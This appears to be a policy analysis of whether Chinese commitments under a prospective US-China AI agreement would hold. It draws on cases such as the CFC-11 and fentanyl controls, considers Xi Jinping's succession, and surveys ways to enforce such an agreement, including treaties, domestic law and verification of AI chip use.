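Manufacturers used CFC-11, a gas that destroys the ozone layer, to make insulating foam. The Montreal Protocol, a treaty that China joined in 1991, required all countries to stop producing the gas by 2010. China reported that it had stopped early. The treaty's fund had helped pay to close China's factories.

In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that someone appeared to be making the gas again. Its concentration in the air was falling more slowly than expected, which implied annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, since 2012.

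*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019), by Matthew Rigby and colleagues, identified much of the source. Monitoring stations on islands in South Korea and Japan had recorded spikes in CFC-11, and the team used weather models to trace the air back to its origin. They concluded that eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. That increase accounted for at least 40–60% of the global rise.

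Chinese foam makers used CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives and worked well. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, contacted foam makers in 2018, and 18 companies in ten provinces confirmed that they used it.

Chinese officials disputed how much of the rise these companies could explain, but they inspected the foam industry. Police raided illegal producers, and the environment ministry tightened its monitoring of carbon tetrachloride, which manufacturers use to make CFC-11. A court in Zhejiang province later jailed the head of a foam company.

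Using data from the same monitoring stations, Sunyoung Park and colleagues estimated in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (2021) that the region's annual CFC-11 emissions fell by about 10,000 tonnes between 2014–2017 and 2019, to about 5,000 tonnes. That was at or below the level before the illegal production began. Some of the illegal gas remains trapped in foam and will leak out for decades.

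This is the clearest failure of control among the cases. The central government had nothing to gain from cheap foam and risked considerable embarrassment, and it stopped most of the production within about two years of foreign scientists publishing their evidence. Park's data suggest that production may have begun to fall in 2017, before the first paper appeared, so foreign exposure may not have been the only cause. A wider campaign against industrial pollution was already under way.

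For about five years, local officials had either missed the illegal factories or left them alone. Only air samples collected outside China showed how large the problem was.

### Fentanyl, and talks that China switched off

Fentanyl, a powerful synthetic opioid, has killed hundreds of thousands of Americans. Chinese chemists used to evade the law by slightly altering the molecule each time the government banned a version of it. In Buenos Aires in December 2018, Xi promised Trump that China would control all fentanyl-type drugs as a single class. The rule took effect on 1 May 2019.

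China kept this promise, and direct shipments of finished fentanyl to the United States fell sharply. Chinese suppliers then began selling the ingredients, often legal chemicals with other uses, to Mexican gangs that made the drug. The promise was clearly worded but too narrow to prevent this. The trade was also hard to control because thousands of small chemical companies and brokers could sell the ingredients online.

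Political disputes did more damage to cooperation between the two countries' police. In May 2020 the US put trade restrictions on a Chinese police forensics institute over abuses in Xinjiang. China complained that the institute was central to its work against fentanyl. On 2 August 2022, Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Three days later China cancelled three sets of military talks and suspended cooperation in five other areas, including drugs and climate change.

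None of these subjects was related to Pelosi's trip. Vanda Felbab-Brown of the Brookings Institution has argued, fairly, that Beijing treats anti-drug cooperation as a reward for good relations and withholds it when they sour. A Chinese official could answer, also fairly, that Washington linked unrelated subjects first by punishing a police laboratory over Xinjiang.

China and the United States resumed military contacts and cooperation on drug control after Xi met Biden in California in November 2023, about 15 months after China had suspended them. The United States lifted its restrictions on the forensics institute at the same time. Drug control remained a bargaining chip under Trump, who imposed a tariff over fentanyl in 2025 and halved it that November, when China restricted exports of 13 drug ingredients to North America.

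China's fentanyl law, a domestic rule with its own offices and penalties, stayed in force throughout the suspension. The crisis ended Beijing's talks with American police, but Beijing did not make fentanyl legal again to punish them.

China suspended arms control talks, as it had the drug talks. American and Chinese officials met in Washington in November 2023 for their first arms control consultation in nearly five years. In July 2024 China suspended plans for a second round because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

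China also refused to talk during an actual incident. On 4 February 2023, just after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart. China later said it had declined because Washington had not created the right atmosphere.

Whether any of this broke a promise is debatable. China had not promised to keep talking whatever happened, and it announced the suspensions openly. Governments often cancel meetings to show anger, and Washington postponed its secretary of state's visit to Beijing over the balloon. But that defense is weaker for a crisis line, which is meant for moments when at least one side is angry.

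### Which failures would an AI agreement resemble?

The table gives a judgement on each cause. Those about hacking and Phase One are the least certain.

| Promise | Choice by the leadership | Failure of control | Wording | Retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No commercial hacking, 2015 | Probably the main cause of renewed theft | Partly: contractors and criminals took part | Serious gap: depends on the thief's intent | Possible after 2018 |
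| Spratly statement, 2015 | Main cause | None likely | Serious gap: an intention, with no agreed text | Weak excuse: building came first |
| Phase One purchases, 2020 | Important in 2021 | Limited: depended partly on private buyers | Clear | Little evidence |
| CFC-11 ban | Unlikely | Main cause | Clear | None |
| Fentanyl controls, 2019 | Kept the rule | Yes: small firms sold ingredients | Clear but too narrow | Did not affect the rule |
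| Police, military and arms-control talks, 2022 and 2024 | Open decision to suspend | None | No duty to continue | Main cause |

The AI incident channel that the two governments agreed on in September 2026 would most resemble the talks that China suspended. The greatest danger to it is an unrelated quarrel over Taiwan or computer chips. Beijing might formally suspend the channel or simply decline to talk, as it did over the balloon. A fifteen-month break would leave both governments without a warning system for accidents that can spread in hours.

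The cyber hotline that Xi and Obama announced in September 2015 is a useful guide to how long such a channel takes to build. China's police ministry reported that it was running the following August, according to Segal. By then, officials had held two rounds of talks and practised with simulated incidents. At the same pace, the AI channel would open in August 2027. The cyber hotline also had a head start, because its fact sheet named the Chinese ministries that would take part.

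The list left out the armed forces, which Mattis considered a serious flaw because civilian police can't enter a Chinese military base to investigate.

A limit on training could fail in at least two ways. A private company might train a forbidden model to make money, which would resemble the CFC-11 case. Beijing would have good reason to stop the company once it knew, and it has shown that it can. Or an intelligence agency or the military might want the model, which would resemble the case of the hacking pledge. The work would be secret, contractors would be useful, and the leadership might benefit from the breach.

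For commitments on the most powerful AI systems, the hacking pledge is probably a closer match than the CFC-11 case. No Chinese leader needed CFC-11, but many would want an AI system that put China ahead of the United States. Developers could also exploit the wording of a commitment. Just as drug suppliers moved from fentanyl to its ingredients, an AI company might stay under a cap on training compute and use its extra computing power to improve the model afterwards.

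A limit on AI training would be harder to check than either of these two commitments. The banned gas drifted out to sea, where foreign scientists could measure it, and a hacked company may find traces of the thief. A secret training run leaves neither kind of evidence. It needs many chips and a lot of electricity, which satellites and trade records may help reveal, but ordinary data centres need them too.

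Violations of an AI commitment would also need to be caught faster. The extra CFC-11 emissions began in about 2013, scientists reported them in 2018, and they had fallen by 2019. The ozone layer could survive that delay without lasting harm. But a developer can train a powerful AI model in months, and closing the data centre afterwards would not erase copies of the model.

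## What could happen to an AI agreement when Xi Jinping leaves office?

Xi Jinping is 73. An AI agreement signed in 2027 and meant to last 15 years would run until he was almost 90, so a successor would probably have to honor it for part of that time. Nobody outside Xi's circle, and perhaps nobody in it, knows who that would be.

### The succession in late 2026

The Party's Central Committee, whose roughly 200 full members formally elect the top leaders, decided in October 2026 to hold the 21st Party Congress in the second half of 2027 (Xinhua, *CPC plenum concludes, adopting resolution on persevering with full, rigorous Party self-governance*, 2026). Observers widely expect Xi to secure a fourth term there (The Straits Times, *China’s Communist Party pledges tighter discipline ahead of 2027 congress*). He would be 79 when that term ended.

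Xi has no apparent heir. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, 64, is the youngest member of the Politburo Standing Committee. Xulio Ríos, a Spanish China scholar, told EFE that Ding was someone to watch, but he saw no conclusive sign that Xi was preparing Ding to take over.

Purges have thinned the leadership. The October meeting confirmed the expulsion of 33 people from the Party, among them Ma Xingrui, a former Politburo member. The CPC Central Committee's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026) records that 279 members attended (162 full and 117 alternate), compared with 315 a year earlier. Chen Gang of the National University of Singapore told The Straits Times that the Party had expelled about a fifth of the full members, all of whom had passed its checks in 2022.

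The armed forces have lost the most. The Central Military Commission had seven members in 2022 and now has only two active members, Xi and General Zhang Shengmin, a leading figure in the military's anti-corruption campaign. If Xi died tomorrow, Zhang would be the only serving member who could say what the commission had accepted about military AI.

It is hard to tell whether the purges make Xi safer. In *Plotting the Course to Xi's Fourth Term*, Czin (2025) argued that the fall of officials Xi had recently promoted showed his strength, and that losses among his oldest associates would be a better sign of trouble. One of those associates, General Zhang Youxia, whose father served alongside Xi's in the civil war, has since fallen too. By Czin's test that should count as a warning, but the Central Committee approved the October expulsions and Xi still seems to face no organised opposition.

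### Why Xi hasn't named an heir

Until 2018, China's constitution limited the president to two consecutive five-year terms. The Party leadership and the chairmanship of the military commission, which matter far more, never had a formal limit. But the presidential limit gave officials a date by which they could expect a change of leader, and Hu Jintao gave up all three posts as his second presidential term was ending. Since the legislature removed the limit, Xi can legally keep all three for life.

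Naming an heir would be risky for Xi, as Neil Thomas explains in Asia Society's *Xi Jinping's Succession Dilemma*. Officials would start taking their cues from the heir, and Xi's opponents would have someone to rally around. Allies he had passed over might turn against the heir or Xi himself. Xi also made enemies through his anti-corruption campaign and may fear for his safety after leaving office.

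Xi's succession poses the kind of commitment problem that Fearon described between states. An heir can promise to protect Xi's policies and family, but once he controls the Party and the army, nobody can hold him to it. Xi knows this from experience. The Chinese writer Deng Yuwen observes in Fakti's *Xi Jinping knows what kind of successor he is looking for* that Xi seemed moderate and willing to cooperate as heir, and built a system around himself only after he had power. Deng thinks Xi wants a successor who is strong enough to run the system but who won't praise him in life and denounce him afterwards, as Khrushchev did to Stalin, though there may be no such person.

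According to Czin, every heir apparent in the history of the People's Republic except Hu Jintao and Xi ended up dead, purged, arrested or marginalised.

Because Xi has no heir, a foreign government can't sound out the next leader about an AI agreement or ask him to endorse it in public. According to Czin, if a civilian born in the 1960s or later joins the Standing Committee at the 2027 congress and also becomes a vice chairman of the military commission, Xi has probably chosen a successor. No civilian other than Xi has sat on that commission since 2012.

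### The negotiators may leave before Xi does

An informal rule requires Politburo members to retire if they are 68 or older at a Party Congress. Xi exempted himself in 2022. If he enforced the rule on everyone else in 2027, Ding Xuexiang would be the only other member of the present Standing Committee to stay.

An AI agreement could easily lose most of its senior Chinese sponsors while Xi is still in charge. According to Czin's tables, He Lifeng, who led the September US–China talks in New York, and Cai Qi, who oversees the internet regulator, were born in 1955, Foreign Minister Wang Yi in 1953, and Zhao Leji, whose committee would vote on a treaty, in 1957. All four are past the age limit, though Xi will probably make some exceptions. Their government posts would normally change hands at the legislature's session in March 2028.

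Xi would know their replacements less well. Ruby Osman of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation in London, told The Straits Times that these retirements would test whether Xi could get the same commitment from officials who lack long personal ties to him. Some replacements may not stay in office long. In 2023 Xi removed his foreign minister, Qin Gang, within months of promoting him. Liu Jianchao, the diplomat many saw as Wang Yi's most likely successor, was among the 33 people expelled in October.

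### If Xi hands over to a chosen heir

Richard McGregor and Jude Blanchette's 2021 report, also called *After Xi*, considers outcomes from a peaceful transfer of power to a split in the leadership. An orderly handover is the best of these for an AI agreement, but it may be a long way off. Deng Yuwen expects Xi to rule until about 2037 while building up a group of candidates to succeed him, mostly born between 1967 and 1975.

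An heir who had spent years in the leadership would already know the agreement, and Xi could have him defend it publicly before he took over. In his first year, the new General Secretary could confirm it with the support of the Standing Committee. He could also reverse it, but that would mean criticising a living predecessor whose allies still ran many of the ministries. He would find it easier to neglect the agreement, by holding the dialogue less often or leaving a dispute between the regulator and the army unresolved.

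If the two governments set up the AI incident channel before Xi leaves office, it would very likely still have staff afterwards. China hands over power in stages, which gives officials time to adjust. Xi became General Secretary on 15 November 2012 but did not become president until 14 March 2013. If the NPC Standing Committee had approved a treaty that winter, Hu Jintao, who was still president, would have signed the ratification while Xi ran the Party.

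A succession plan can also collapse. Thomas warns that Xi might change his mind about an heir several times, as Mao did. If a foreign government had put great effort into building ties with an heir who was later dropped, his support for an AI agreement could make others distrust it.

### If Xi retires but keeps control

Xi might give up the Party's top post but remain chairman of the Central Military Commission, as Jiang Zemin did from 2002 until September 2004. Deng Xiaoping held that chairmanship through most of the 1980s while younger men led the Party.

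Foreign visitors could misjudge who was in charge. In May 1989 Zhao Ziyang, then General Secretary, told the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev that the Party still needed Deng Xiaoping for its most important decisions. The Party had secretly agreed to this two years earlier.

An AI agreement would then depend on two people. The new General Secretary could confirm the civilian parts, such as tests for company models, but he could not make commitments about military data centres without Xi. Either man could probably block an open reversal if he cared enough. Neglect would be more likely where their responsibilities overlapped, for instance if a company the regulator supervised also did secret work for the army.

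The incident channel would still be staffed, but an urgent warning might need approval from both Xi and his successor, and the delay could matter more than any disagreement between them. Xi's continued presence would at least discourage his successor from dropping the agreement to look independent.

Thomas doubts that Xi would choose this arrangement, because Xi has worked to strengthen the formal powers of the General Secretary and to stop retired leaders from interfering. He might change his mind as he ages, and keeping control of the army would be an obvious way to protect himself from a successor he didn't trust.

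### If Xi dies or falls seriously ill

The Party's rules for choosing a leader would help least if the General Secretary died in office, which is when China would need them most. Under the Party charter, the Central Committee elects the General Secretary at a full meeting, called a plenum, from the members of the Politburo Standing Committee. The Politburo convenes the plenum, but the General Secretary convenes the Politburo, so after his death nobody would have clear authority to start the process.

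Thomas suggests that Cai Qi could step in. Cai runs the Central Secretariat, which handles the Politburo's daily work, and could claim that this role entitles it to call a meeting. A small group might then choose the next General Secretary. A quorum of the Central Committee is 103 members, so Thomas calculates that 52 votes would be enough, provided that 13 Politburo members first agreed to hold the plenum. These figures date from 2024, before the latest purges. Any winner would want much broader support, and he would need the backing of the security services however many votes he received.

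The vice president would automatically take over the state presidency. He would gain the formal power to ratify treaties, but could use it only as the NPC Standing Committee decided. He would not inherit control of the military. The Central Committee would have to choose a new chairman for the Party's military commission, and several rival candidates could ask General Zhang for help.

In the first weeks after Xi leaves office, nobody could confirm an AI agreement with much authority. Nobody would have a strong reason to reverse it either, since the contenders would be busy competing to succeed him. Regulators would probably keep following their last instructions. A company or military unit that wanted to exceed a limit on training would have an unusually good chance to do it, because the leaders who might punish it would be distracted. A new General Secretary could confirm the agreement,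 but he might spend the rest of the year on appointments first.

Even if the channel were staffed, it might be useless, because a warning would need approval from China's top leaders. A duty officer with nobody to ask would probably say nothing, at a time when American officials might already be nervous about who controlled China's forces.

A long illness could be worse for an AI agreement than Xi's sudden death, because he would still hold every post, his aides might hide his condition, and nobody could safely propose replacing him.

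### If rivals force Xi out

Insiders brought down two-thirds of deposed authoritarian rulers, according to research by Milan Svolik that Thomas cites. Yuhua Wang's study of Chinese emperors found that elites murdered, deposed or otherwise forced out almost 60% of those whose reigns did not end with a natural death. Neither figure measures the chance that Xi will be removed, because both leave out rulers who held power until they died naturally.

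Thomas thought an economic depression, a failed military adventure or a purge of Xi's closest allies might provoke a revolt. Purges of allies have already begun, according to EFE's summary of an analysis by Czin and Allie Matthias of the Brookings Institution. The Jamestown Foundation's *Terminal Authority* describes the military and security apparatus as "visibly fractured and contested" and predicts that Xi's ability to dictate terms will weaken over time. But the purges also make plotting very dangerous, and Xi still controls appointments, the police and the army.

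If Xi were forced out, the people who removed him would need to justify it. Accusing him of giving in to Washington would give them an obvious reason to withdraw from an AI agreement. If they instead accused him of isolating China and damaging its economy, they might confirm the agreement within weeks to win goodwill abroad. In either case, they would owe favours to the generals who had supported them, so they would be more likely to ignore a limit on military AI than any other part of the agreement.

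The Soviet Union offers an encouraging precedent for the incident channel. In 1963 Nikita Khrushchev and John F. Kennedy set up a hotline between Moscow and Washington. Kennedy was killed that November, and Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in October 1964. The hotline stayed open, and when war broke out in the Middle East in June 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used it to reach Lyndon Johnson.

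The Washington-Moscow hotline had a written agreement that specified its cables and terminals, and the Cuban missile crisis had badly frightened both governments. The AI channel has no such published arrangements, so new leaders might not inherit a working channel.

### Continuity or a break?

One reason to expect continuity is that Xi strengthened a strategy the Party elite already shared, as The Asan Forum argued. Thomas thinks foreign policy is less likely to change after Xi than economic policy, because leaders in Beijing and Washington now treat competition with each other as a priority. A successor might seek calmer relations while he dealt with problems at home, but a lasting reconciliation would be hard to achieve. Even if the strategy continued, a successor could drop a limit on AI training while still aiming to catch up with the United States.

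One reason to expect a break is that much of the present system depends on Xi. Rudd, in *What Will a Post-Xi China Look Like?*, asks whether younger loyalists will take Xi's ideology further or let it fade, as Maoism faded after 1976. Thomas thinks a new leader might want a show of force to prove his control of the military, and a naval confrontation would be enough to interrupt unrelated AI talks.

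China's last successions give some support to both sides.

Mao chose Hua Guofeng as his successor about five months before he died in September 1976. Hua had Mao's widow and her allies arrested within a month of Mao's death, and by the end of 1978 Deng Xiaoping had outmanoeuvred Hua. Economic policy changed enormously, but China kept to the understanding Mao had reached with Richard Nixon in 1972, which was a political commitment rather than a treaty. The two governments' liaison offices, opened in 1973, kept working throughout the power struggle and became embassies in March 1979.

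Other partners did much worse. China ended its aid to Albania and Vietnam in July 1978 and invaded Vietnam in February 1979. Joseph Torigian links the war to Deng's need to prove his control of the army. China under Deng also valued the United States as a partner against the Soviet Union, and Vietnam had moved to the Soviet side. In this succession, the new leaders kept the commitments they still found useful.

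Hu Jintao took over the Party from Jiang Zemin in 2002 without a purge, though Jiang kept the army for almost two more years. China had joined the World Trade Organization 11 months earlier, and Hu's government largely made the tariff cuts that were still due over the following years. The cuts hurt some Chinese producers, so they are better evidence that a commitment can survive a change of leader than a promise that hurt no one would be. However, Chinese exporters also gained a great deal from membership.

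The 2012 handover looked orderly in the end but was tense at the time. The Party had just brought down Bo Xilai, a Politburo member with ambitions for higher office, and Jost and Mattingly recall rumours in Beijing of coup attempts and tanks on the streets. Xi disappeared from public view for two weeks that September and missed a meeting with Hillary Clinton, the US secretary of state. Even so, the main annual US-China dialogue was held again in July 2013, with new heads of both delegations.

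In all three cases, Chinese officials kept talking to Washington through the change of leader. A successor therefore seems unlikely to openly renounce an AI agreement in the first year, unless rivals had forced Xi out by attacking his American policy. Quiet neglect seems a bigger danger that year. These cases are an imperfect guide, though, because the two peaceful handovers followed rules that Xi has since dismantled, and after Mao's death China had no private companies that could train a dangerous AI system while its leaders were distracted.

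Later years could be harder to predict. Thomas expects more policy continuity from a successor if China is doing well when Xi leaves. The earlier promises on Hong Kong and nuclear testing also ran into problems, or alleged problems, about eight years after a change of leader.

### How much risk comes from the succession itself?

A simple calculation can show how a change of leader compares with other dangers to an agreement. The numbers below illustrate how the answer depends on the assumptions and are not estimates.

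Let d be the chance each year that Xi leaves office, r the chance that his successor reverses the agreement, and n the number of years. The chance that he leaves at some point in those years is 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ, so the chance that turnover ends the agreement is

r × [1 − (1 − d)ⁿ].

Suppose d, the chance that Xi leaves office in any given year, is 5%. He then has about a 60% chance of staying for ten years (0.95^10) and about a 40% chance of leaving. If his successor would have a 30% chance of reversing the agreement, the risk from turnover is about 12% over the decade (0.40 × 0.30).

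Suppose there is also a 3% chance each year of a serious breach unrelated to turnover, such as a secret military project or a company that escapes supervision. Over ten years, the chance of such a breach is about 26%, more than twice the risk from turnover. If the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them ends the agreement is about 35%, slightly less than their sum because both could happen.

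| Assumptions | Xi leaves within ten years | Risk from turnover | Risk from other breaches | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case: 5% departure, 30% reversal, 3% breach | 40% | 12% | 26% | 35% |
| Departure twice as likely: 10% a year | 65% | 20% | 26% | 41% |
| Successor twice as likely to reverse: 60% | 40% | 24% | 26% | 44% |
| Both of these changes | 65% | 39% | 26% | 55% |
| Starting case, but breaches fall to 1% a year | 40% | 12% | 10% | 20% |

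With the starting figures for departure and breach, turnover would become a larger danger than breach only if a successor would reverse the agreement more than about 65% of the time. Cutting the yearly risk of breach from 3% to 1% would lower the total risk over the decade more than guaranteeing that Xi stays in office throughout, which would leave the total at 26%.

A constant 5% annual chance of leaving office is unrealistic for Xi, who is in his seventies. If his chance of leaving started at 3% a year and rose by one percentage point each year, he would have a 54% chance of leaving within ten years, and the risk from turnover would be about 16%. More of that risk would fall in the later years. A planned retirement would also be more likely around the party congresses of 2032 and 2037 than in the years between.

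The two dangers may be linked. A contested succession could make breaches more likely for a year or two, as rival leaders compete for the army's support and stop watching the companies. The value of r also depends on how Xi leaves. It might be quite low for an heir he chose and much higher for rivals who overthrew him, since cross-national research links broken commitments to new leaders whose supporters differ from their predecessors'.

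By the same calculation, a change of leader looks riskier on the American side, because the US constitution makes Trump's departure in January 2029 close to certain. If his successor also had a 30% chance of reversing the agreement, the risk from that handover would be two and a half times the risk from Xi's departure in the starting case.

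## What could make a Chinese AI commitment last longer?

A government designing an AI agreement should worry about ordinary breaches at least as much as about a change of leader. Six measures could help: ratification as a treaty, domestic law, endorsement in Party documents, permanent technical staff, small reciprocal steps and verification. China already uses some of them for AI, mostly where it gives up little by doing so.

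### Ratification as a treaty

China has ratified one treaty about AI. On 6 November 2026 the NPC Standing Committee approved the agreement setting up the World AI Cooperation Organization, 16 weeks after Wang Yi signed it in Shanghai (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026)). The Chinese business outlet Yicai reported that China was the first member to ratify, which foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called a sign of "firm commitment".

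This is an exception to China's usual non-binding promises on AI, but it requires little of China. According to the Russian business site Klerk.ru, the organisation will help countries share technology, align their strategies and run joint research. None of that would make a Chinese company hold back a dangerous model. Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* reported that Russia and Brazil were among the first 29 signatories. The Business Times' *Waico* pointed out that no member of the G7 or the European Union was among them.

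A treaty limiting AI systems would mainly help against a leader who wanted to leave openly or to suspend cooperation during a dispute over something else. Its single agreed text would also leave less room for loose wording, but the treaty would do little about secret breaches or disobedient companies.

The main drawback for China would be losing some freedom to interpret its own promises, especially if the treaty named a tribunal. China's record with tribunals is mixed. It ratified the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1996, then refused to take part in a case the Philippines brought under it and rejected the ruling in 2016. At the World Trade Organization, China has usually changed the offending rule after losing a case. A country that wins there can retaliate with tariffs, whereas the Philippines could do very little to enforce its ruling.

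### A law that companies must obey

Domestic law is the most direct remedy for failures of control because it gives regulators power over the companies that train models. It can also survive a diplomatic quarrel, as China's fentanyl rule did.

China still had no national AI law on 4 November 2026, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), though officials had repeatedly promised that year to speed up work on one. In March the justice minister, He Rong, said the government would speed up its research on AI legislation. In July the NDRC promised faster progress on an AI Law, the technology site IT Home reported. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of the NDRC's innovation department, promised to accelerate "basic and comprehensive" legislation. It is hard to tell whether these promises reflect a rising priority or slow progress.

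Wang indicated that the rules might include safety standards covering a model's whole life, from development to use, and said developers should disclose risks, incidents and security flaws, according to Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn*, a Vietnamese report. Rules that applied from development onward could cover models that no company offers to the public, which most binding Chinese rules now do not cover. A duty to disclose incidents would also give Beijing information to share through the AI incident channel.

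These rules would slow companies down, so the NDRC plans transition periods. According to SBS's *중, '통제 불능' 우려 확산에 AI 규제 강화*, a South Korean report, it also plans regulatory sandboxes, which let companies experiment under looser rules, and regular reviews to amend outdated provisions. Reviews could keep the law up to date but would also give companies regular chances to weaken it.

The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, contains a short article on AI. It commits the state to support AI research and computing infrastructure, and to strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision. It sets no test that a model must pass. TC260's framework is much more specific about loss of control, but developers don't have to follow it.

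Beijing could make part of that framework a mandatory standard without waiting for the AI law. It has done this for a simpler problem. Since September 2025, a mandatory national standard has governed how companies label AI-generated content.

Chinese officials can also write precise thresholds. In October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. They would cover core technology for models that were trained on sensitive data and have at least 2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), as well as models that rank in the world's top ten on measures such as performance. The ministry said the controls would help to keep AI "under human control", according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. The draft would not stop a company from training such a model and using it in China, but officials could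 set similar thresholds for safety testing.

Chinese legal scholars have gone further than the government. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* describes three academic drafts of an AI law. One, from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, would require companies to let staff report safety concerns and would set a penalty of at least 12 months' wages for retaliation. Such drafts sometimes influence legislation. Law professor Zhang Xinbao led work on a draft privacy law in 2019, and the law China adopted two years later resembled it in some respects.

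Even a strict AI law would probably not cover military projects.

### Endorsement by the Party

Officials read Party Congress reports and five-year plans to learn what their superiors will reward. If these documents endorsed a limit on AI, local officials would have a reason to enforce it, and a new leader would find it more awkward to drop.

Numerical targets can change how officials act, though not always sensibly. China's plan for 2006–2010 set a target of cutting the energy used per unit of economic output by 20%. The official reduction was 19.1%, and as the deadline approached, some local officials cut electricity to factories and homes to meet the target.

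AI safety has no comparable target. In 2024 the Central Committee called for a system to supervise AI safety, and the Party's recommendations for the 2026–2030 plan included stronger AI governance alongside much wider use of AI. Báo Mới reported that under the same plan China will also keep encouraging open AI development, which could conflict with a limit on publishing powerful models.

A general endorsement requires almost nothing of the Party, and a later congress could leave it out. The report to the 2027 Party Congress would be more informative if it named a duty, such as testing every powerful model before release, than if it repeated that humans must control AI.

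### Permanent technical staff

The NPC Standing Committee removed Li Lecheng as minister of industry and information technology on the same day it ratified the AI treaty, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). His ministry co-signs China's AI rules. An agreement that relied on his personal contacts would have lost them that day, but engineers and desk officers can stay in their posts when a minister is removed.

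Permanent staff can help with both loose wording and failures of control. They can decide what counts as an incident before one happens, practise sending warnings and notice when a company stops reporting. This takes little money. Beijing would find it harder to let specialists talk to foreigners without clearing every sentence first.

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that frequent summits become valuable when they build "enough institutional capacity" that presidents don't have to intervene in every dispute. China has little of this capacity so far, either at its AI safety institute or for the incident channel.

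But experts can't protect their own exchanges from politics. In the mid-1990s American and Chinese nuclear laboratories began working together on ways to guard nuclear material. The work stopped after a 1999 US congressional report accused China of stealing nuclear secrets. Cooperation later resumed, and a joint nuclear security centre opened in Beijing in 2016.

AI exchanges could face the same problem. The Straits Times reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned before the Shenzhen summit because of a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University told the newspaper that the fallout could add to anti-China feeling in Washington.

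### Small reciprocal steps

Two governments can divide a large promise into small ones, so that neither loses much if the other cheats. In the earlier example, the expected loss from cheating was 7.2, so a government would cheat if it could gain 12 from a single exchange. If the two sides split that exchange into four parts worth 3 each, the gain from cheating on any one part would be smaller than the expected loss, as long as plenty of cooperation still lay ahead.

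Splitting a commitment into small steps reduces the leadership's temptation to break its word. It also lets either side pause one step during a quarrel without ending the whole arrangement. This works best for things that governments hand over once, such as a testing method or a warning about a software flaw. It works less well for a permanent cap on training, because once the cap is fully in effect, a government that cheats can still take the whole gain at once.

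Governments can take small steps quickly. On 27 September 1991 George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from abroad, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. They did this without a treaty or inspections, and the United States later complained that Russia had not kept all its promises.

A ChinaFile contributor suggests starting AI commitments with biology, where the United States and China might agree to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Neither government wants a terrorist to make a virus, so neither has much reason to cheat. Wang also called on countries to share information about security flaws. Washington could test his offer on a small scale by proposing that each side disclose one flaw, though both countries' intelligence services might object.

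### Verification

Verification is the main defence against secret breaches because it makes them more likely to be detected, whether the leadership ordered them or a company hid them from Beijing too. Of the six devices, it would also have the biggest drawback for China, because inspectors might learn about its chips, models and military computing.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes locating AI chips first. Inspectors would visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none were removed. Governments could begin this now if they let inspectors in. The paper favours tracking chips over searching for secret data centres, partly because few companies can make advanced chips.

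The next step is to show that nobody has used those chips for a forbidden training run. Each data centre would keep a register of what its chips did, a method called compute accounting. Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, for a total of 7.2 million chip-hours. If inspectors can confirm the register for 7 million of them, 200,000 remain unexplained, so a forbidden training run that needed 2 million could not have happened there that month.

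Inspectors could check the declared work by rerunning samples of it in a data centre that both governments trusted not to leak secrets. Such a centre would be difficult to build because each side would suspect the other's equipment.

Scher and Thiergart also consider how to check safety tests. Inspectors have to know that the tested model is the one the developer actually uses, but the developer wants to keep the model secret. Secure hardware could help by running only code that both sides had approved, but today's chips may not withstand attacks by a determined state. Safety testing is also a young science, so even a genuine result may not show whether a model is safe.

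*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking whether each declared project did what its owner claimed and checking whether anyone ran a large project without declaring it. It proposes six largely independent layers of checks, aimed at projects that use thousands of AI chips for months.

| Layer | What inspectors would examine | What is not ready |
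|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Records of each chip's activity | Several technical and security problems remain; some chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Suitable devices, and a way to match the data to declared work |
| Sensors outside chips | Physical signs such as power use | Sensors, tamper-proof enclosures and trusted computers for the analysis |
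| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Could start soon, but nobody knows how well they would work |
| Interviews | Whether staff accounts agree | Could start soon, with the same uncertainty |
| National intelligence | Human sources and intercepted communications | Already exists, but other countries can't easily check its findings |

Baker and colleagues think that a complete version of each layer could verify compliance by itself, and that several together would make up for one another's weaknesses. But they don't expect the three technical layers to be dependable without much more research, pilot projects and attempts to find their faults.

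Scher and Thiergart are similarly cautious, saying that most of the methods they studied need years of development. Engineers could probably design and test one device for monitoring chips in under two years, though, and then fit it to existing hardware. In the meantime, more physical access can often make up for missing technology. Neither study resolves how to choose the right limit. A government could prove that it had obeyed a cap on computation and still have built a dangerous model.

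The methods closest to being ready would be hard for China to accept. A Chinese engineer who reported a secret project to foreign inspectors could face prison, and the scholars' draft law might not protect him. Chip features also face resistance. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chips, after American lawmakers proposed location tracking for exported chips. Beijing might accept a feature that China and the United States designed together and that American data centres also used.

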